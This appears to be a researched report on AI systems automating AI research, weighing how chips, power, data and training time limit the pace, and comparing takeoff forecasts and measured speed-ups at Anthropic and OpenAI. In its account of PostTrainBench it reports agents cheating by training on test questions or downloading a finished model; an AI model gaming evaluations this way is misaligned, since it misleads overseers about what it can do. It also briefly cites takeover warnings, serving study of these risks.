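# How far chips, electricity and data limit self-improving AI research and retraining on AI-made data

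## What is the self-improvement loop, and what does it run on?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It has become a practical question because AI companies now delegate much of their own programming and research to their models. Some forecasters expect the process to speed up until years of progress happen in months. Others doubt this because each step takes chips, electricity, data and time, and a more capable model does not automatically provide more of these.

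People use the term both strictly and loosely. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Nobody has built such a system. In the looser sense, which includes partial automation, the process has begun.

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier companies, those with the most capable models, publish little about how they build them. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published a fuller account. In November 2026 it released six models with their data, code and training logs. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

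Pre-training takes most of the computing, so the team could not settle its main choices by trial and error at full size. It first trained small models to learn how the size of each adjustment should shrink as a model grows, and it chose its mix of web text, code and mathematics by predicting from small experiments how a full-size model would score.

In pre-training, the model learned to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of text. The run went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after the model's error suddenly jumped. A shorter stage called mid-training followed, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and much longer documents. Frontier models now generally have such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

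Post-training is further training of an existing model. The team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its model, each for a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each version attempted tasks, a verifier scored the results, and training strengthened whatever had led to success. A verifier is any test, proof checker, grader or experiment that checks whether an output is right. The team then merged the five versions and fine-tuned the result on worked demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time and was followed by safety tests and release.

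AI systems now take part in most of this. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase and could run experiments that researchers had specified, but humans still mostly chose which problems to work on. OpenAI says it uses AI agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models" (quoted in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

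### One turn of the loop

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, divides improvement into proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes. For example, a company's AI system might propose a new blend of training data or faster training code, then train small models with and without the change and compare them. Useful changes go into the recipe for the next model. The company trains that model and uses it for research, where it may find better changes than its predecessor did, or find them with less computing.

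The last step closes the loop, and it can fail even when every other step succeeds. Liu and colleagues stress that a system can get better at its tasks from one version to the next without getting any better at finding improvements. For example, a model that writes better legal briefs than its predecessor isn't necessarily better at AI research.

### What each turn uses up

The supply of AI research labour depends on *inference compute*, the computing power used to run finished models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough to run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. They divide the 10 trillion or so tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models used on tasks of up to eight hours in one test of AI research. The estimate assumes AI systems as good as human experts that cost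 no more to run than today's models, and it leaves no computing power for paying customers.

Those workers also need chips to try out ideas (*experiment compute*) and to train the model that the company will release (*training compute*). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%. Inference has since taken a growing share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large that share is now. A company can move chips between these uses, but a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot test that researcher's idea at the same time.

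A turn also takes data to train on, and it takes calendar time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more.

Compute depends on chips, electricity and money. Each server that trained the *K2-Horizon* models holds eight Nvidia H200 chips rated at 700 watts each, so its AI chips can draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the other processors or cooling. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund much of the companies' spending, and that funding depends on what investors expect of future models.

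### Fast and slow loops

An improvement in software can feed back into AI research almost at once. When researchers find a way to run a model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. This is the software loop, and Chan and colleagues focus on it because of its speed.

AI can also help make more and better chips, a process this report calls the hardware loop. AI already assists in chip design, and robots might one day do more of the work in chip factories. These improvements give researchers more computing power only after years of manufacturing and construction.

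In the economic loop, better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, and companies spend that money on more chips and data to build even better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already operating within individual companies. They expect such effects to be slower across the whole economy, because AI must first raise output generally.

Two terms that people often confuse with recursive self-improvement differ in speed. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. In a *software intelligence explosion*, better software compresses years of AI progress into months or less on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, which could also happen far too gradually to count as one.

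### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that once AI systems do all the research, acceleration must follow. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn, until human intelligence was left far behind.

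The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine will be. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also showed how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

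Chalmers found the thesis fairly plausible. He argued that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any broad scale of minds, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad thinks this defence is much too brief. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his reply, the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while machine intelligence grew by much less. This is evidence against the view that intelligence rises in step with hardware. It is weaker evidence about what a cleverer designer could do with the same hardware, which is what Good's argument depends on.

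Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a condition that one could in principle measure. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms have raised it a great deal: by one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. (Multiplying *A* by the physical computation in a training run gives *effective compute*, a common yardstick for progress.) Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which research adds to *A*, and let *C* be the capability of the AI systems doing that research. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% rise in another brings about. With human staff and chips held constant, efficiency keeps accelerating if

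$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The term on the left is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. This effect falls as easy ideas run out, and can turn negative. The product is the self-improvement loop itself, which is how much efficiency adds to capability multiplied by how much capability adds to research.

Suppose a company employs only AI researchers, and each time *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If each doubling of *A* takes three times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce needs one and a half times as long to finish it, so progress slows down even though research is fully automated. The left side of the condition is then about 0.4. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, it takes three quarters as long as the last, so progress speeds up, and the left side is about 1.4.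 The two cases differ only in how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Acceleration may also not last once it starts. If the code that runs a model's calculations already reaches half of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed. A burst of progress from improving this code will fade unless AI systems get equally good at improving something else.

### How a physical limit can slow the loop

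AI progress could slow because computing power stops growing. If chip factories or power grids fall behind, companies can no longer train each model with several times the computation of the last. That would remove a large source of past progress, but it would not by itself rule out a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

A shortage of computing power can also make extra AI labour useless, which would directly limit the software loop. Suppose testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a day and a company has 100,000 chips for experiments. It can test 100 ideas a day, and adding a million AI researchers would only lengthen the queue of untested ideas. Economists call two inputs *complements* if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do, as in this example, and *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.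 Labour could substitute for compute if the extra researchers found tests that needed fewer chips, or learned to predict from tiny models which ideas would work in large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. It matters for forecasts of progress without new chips, which could still hold if the chip industry stalled, but not if labour and compute were strict complements.

Time can limit the loop in the same way. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic met this limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it. If waiting for training runs takes up a third of the time between one model and the next, doing all the other work instantly would make the cycle at most three times as fast.

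### Why frequent retraining might need AI-made data

A company that retrained its model every month would gain little from one more month of human writing. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them. A fast loop would therefore probably rely on *synthetic data*, which AI models have written, rewritten or selected. Models can produce it as quickly as inference compute allows, so it eases the data shortage but increases demand for chips.

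Developers already train models on AI-made data routinely. The *K2-Horizon* team prepared roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training alone, and fine-tuning demonstrations are also mostly synthetic, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. The data often come from a model's own attempts at a problem. In STaR, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, a model writes out its reasoning, a filter discards the poor attempts, and the model trains on the rest. In a later method, Absolute Zero, the model also sets its own problems, and a computer checks both the problem and the answer by running code.

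The checking matters because models that train on other models' raw output can lose accuracy and variety, a failure known as *model collapse*. It also limits how fast models can be retrained. A computer can check a program or a proof quickly, and an AI agent can often measure whether a change to training code made the code faster. In biology, a check can mean a laboratory experiment, so new data would arrive only as fast as the laboratory could produce results.

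## What pace do the forecasts assume?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed fast forecast. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later.

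### The AI 2027 timetable

The story's pace comes from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which starts from a *superhuman coder* in March 2027. This system matches the company's best engineer at all the programming in AI research but works 30 times as fast, and 5% of the company's computing power is enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A *superhuman AI researcher* can also do the rest of the research, including choosing the experiments. A *superintelligent AI researcher* has a lead over the best human researcher twice as large as that human's lead over the company's median researcher. *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best humans in every kind of mental work.

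| Milestone | Median date | Research speed-up | Time to next milestone if humans did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

A speed-up of 25 means that one week of research improves AI software as much as 25 weeks would without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated a speed-up that rises gradually between milestones, so that 19 years of human work takes about four months. They were very uncertain of the result, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed a year for the step that takes four months in the table.

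The 19 years come from a simple rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI will match a median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and the best researcher after five more. That second step multiplies the total by 1.5. The next jump in ability is twice as large, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice over:

$$15\times1.5^2-15\approx19\ \text{years}$$

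If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years.

### What the timetable holds fixed

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the stock of chips, the computation in each training run and the number of human researchers constant from March 2027. Their forecast therefore describes a software intelligence explosion, but one that starts from a very large stock of chips. They assume OpenBrain has computing power equal to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. A companion forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, assumes no significant disruption to supply chains.

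The forecasters do expect limited computing power for experiments to slow progress. They assume that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold but research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next. Much of the fivefold gain comes from using chips better, for example by running smaller experiments and catching bugs before a run starts.

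To estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine everyone at the company working 30 times as fast, which leaves each person a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate of 60% of their current speed if they had a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the standard of the best, then cut the result by about half because identical copies share blind spots, which gave a 26-fold speed-up.

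A second method, based on a survey of five current and former employees of frontier companies, gave 24. The agreement is weak support, since both figures rest on a few people's guesses and include the same factor of 2.5. A third method, which multiplied estimates of each separate gain, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside as too high.

Once AI passes the human level, the timetable depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Without gains in taste, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect limited hardware and waiting times to bring sharply diminishing returns. They think AI's research taste could become at least 1,000 times better than that of the best humans, because they see no sign of returns levelling off among top researchers.

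This method does not model training time separately. At a speed-up of 250, progress that would take humans alone about 60 years would happen during a single three-month training run, so the AI researchers would have to make most of their gains without long runs. Data matters mainly in the first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder will lack research skills because its training tasks did not teach them. Human engineers might need one to 15 years to fix that, partly because it is hard to score answers to tasks such as predicting which experiment will work.

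### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

Eight months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, rebuilt the forecast. With Lifland's median settings, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model had. About two years of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to software research and contained a programming error. Another year came from slower growth in the company's compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute, which the old model had ignored for the years before the superhuman coder. New estimates of how fast coding ability grows accounted for the rest.

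The forecast pace after full automation also changed. In the 2025 timetable, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of gains, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 at the new one. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. Unlike the old timetable, the new model also lets the stock of chips grow, which speeds up progress.

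The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and the AI Futures Project's description of its stages includes no separate delay for training runs. Lifland moved his own median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might run short. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance of arriving within three years, partly because AI might also speed up chip production, which the model leaves out.

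METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a rival model with 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. Its paper, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), criticised the larger model for its sensitivity to one setting, which governs whether each doubling in the length of AI systems' tasks is easier than the last. Changing that setting could move the larger model's forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

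The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had begun to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers and from AI companies' revenue, because nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation.

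The largest revision followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They now define a superhuman AI researcher more loosely, as roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It no longer has to be 30 times as fast.

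Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In the runs of their own model that matched this figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these leave out any further speed-up from automation, but they also assume that the causes of the recent trend, including growth in computing power, will continue.

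Much therefore depends on one estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But she also wrote that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add ever more labour just to keep up the new pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

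### Targets, warnings and lower odds

Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it also serves to motivate staff and investors, though OpenAI can see internal results that outsiders cannot.

Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in a podcast interview that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. These warnings are about loss of control, but they assume very rapid progress.

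Tentative extrapolations by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years after automation is complete, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This speedup would happen only if ideas get harder to find no faster than past data suggest and no other bottleneck emerges.

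Surveys have produced much lower odds. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. The AI 2027 timetable implies about a threefold speedup as soon as the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of ordinary progress to software and half to larger training runs. If software advances five times as fast while training compute keeps growing as before, overall progress is three times as fast.

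The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026): AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century. The institute collected these forecasts in April and May, before METR's findings about Anthropic.

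After those findings, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave his own forecast in a conversation published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel had moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was probably most of a decade away.

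### Predictions that have come due

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this figure to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average, while the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up of research has now exceeded its prediction too. Part of that reversal may come from the change in method, since METR had inside access to Anthropic.

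Other forecasters underestimated the pace. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one its members inferred in November below 4%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored her January predictions. Her forecast for the length of software tasks AI can complete already looked too conservative by early March.

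OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached an earlier target, an "automated research intern". In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that is just beginning. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research was sceptical of that date. AI's recent results in mathematics fit part of the description, but the prediction covers most disciplines.

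### The forecasts side by side

A dash marks a survey, a target or a personal judgement with no single set of modelled inputs.

| Forecast | Pace claimed | Inputs held fixed | Limits left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year | Chips, training compute, human researchers | Separate training time; data after the first step |
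| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's odds) | Full coding automation to superintelligence: 30% within a year, 60% within three | None; compute and staff grow, but more slowly than before | Data shortages and training time in the model; Lifland adjusts for data |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Recent trends, in the simpler methods | Data shortages; deliberate slowdown |
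| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Tenfold pace about 1.5 years after full automation | Chips; how fast ideas get harder to find | Experiment compute, data, training time, hard-to-automate tasks |
| Clark | 60% for AI that can build its successor by the end of 2028 | – | – |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | – | – |
| Christiano, November 2026 | High risk of AI takeover within three years | – | – |
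| METR pilot, 2025 | Threefold growth rate of effective compute by 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work: experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | – | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029: about 20%; full automation: median 2040 | – | – |

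## How much AI research do AI systems do now, and how much faster does it go?

AI systems write nearly all the code at some leading AI companies and carry out a growing part of the research. METR estimates that progress at one of those companies, Anthropic, has become about twice as fast. A company could automate most of its research and still be far from the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups forecast in the AI 2027 timetable.

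### What the companies measure

In January 2025, AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved for use, according to Chan and colleagues. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

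Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task. A separate Claude model used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to grade the tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

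In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. One weakness is that Claude models grade Claude's contribution. The index can also jump, because a small increase that brings Claude's part in a category to most of the work can move the whole category into the share Claude led.

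OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the rise may come from their learning what agents do well.

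OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), explained how the company made an earlier version of this measurement. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the agents look more capable than they are, since research that is hard to judge may also be hard to do. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

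Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 230 working days, the October rate would come to about $550,000, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Coding models' share of research compute had already risen 100-fold by July. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but some of that work produces nothing useful.

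### The arithmetic of partly automated work

Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take 100 days, the unchanged part still takes 20 and the rest now takes 8. The project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

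| Share of the work that goes ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.2 |

If AI did the 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup could not exceed fivefold. The table also shows that automating the first half of the work adds less speed than raising the automated share from 80% to 90%, so small gains today are weak evidence against large ones later.

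Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research. If that share took no time and Claude gave no help elsewhere, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, or from better ideas, which the formula leaves out because it treats the list of tasks as fixed.

Anthropic has already run into this limit in code review, and OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. But AI can also remove bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

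### Why people overestimate their own gains

The clearest evidence on how accurately developers judge AI's effect on their own speed comes from a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the AI tools of early 2025. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

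The trial is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still useful as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable. Developers who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them.

More recent self-reports all point to gains, but the sizes vary widely. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output rises in step with its headcount, this implies that respondents think agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since 60% of the team would do the work of the full team.

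Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from the company's Mythos model. They had better models than most people in METR's survey, and probably fewer limits on using them, so some of the difference may be real. But people may also count work they would never have done without AI. An engineer who asks an agent for five extra charts has produced more, though the charts may add little to the research. Cunningham and colleagues still use gains reported by engineers to calibrate their model, because they have nothing better to use.

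Counts of code have a similar flaw. Redwood Research guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer, compared with a rough doubling of progress, is consistent with that guess.

Even a real gain in staff productivity would not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger than the one it observed, which implies staff working some 40 times as fast. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress doubles once people work about five times as fast, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. On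 those figures, a real fourfold gain would already have sped up progress a lot, which is one reason Redwood doubted that the gain was so large.

### Measuring progress directly

METR avoided the problem of self-reports by measuring how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one measure of model ability.

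Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

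The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone looking only at the public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The finding surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

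METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing and contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that software and compute each accounted for half of earlier progress. If so, and if compute kept growing at its old pace, software must have advanced about 2.8 times as fast as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

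It is harder to establish how much of this acceleration is due to AI, because there is no version of Anthropic without Claude to compare against. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. That 80% would by itself give a speed-up factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

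Anthropic's estimate was similar, though its public wording was more cautious. In a public document in August, the company described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in mid-July.

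A doubling of progress also fits Redwood's view of how labour turns into progress better than Anthropic's. Staff would have to be working about five times as fast on Redwood's guess, which is not far above what they reported, but 40 times as fast on Anthropic's, which nobody has suggested. AI may also have improved the quality of the research, in which case neither conversion applies.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This may be METR's most important finding about physical limits, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

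The measured acceleration also covers a limited kind of ability. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics that centre on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, though a year of early data is too little to rule out a change.

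### Tests of research without human help

Controlled tests can show what agents achieve alone. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to post-train the model for a given benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the base models' developers averaged 51.1%. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they were also building general-purpose models. On a test of calling software functions, one agent's model scored 89% and the developer's version 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. The agents date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

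By August 2026, agents were beating experienced people on some research problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Anthropic in which agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten behaviours could be measured, so an agent could try a method, check its score and try again. Much research can't be scored this way, and methods that work on small models may fail on large ones.

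Agents do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is less likely to be due to chance, and newer, stronger models had not closed it.

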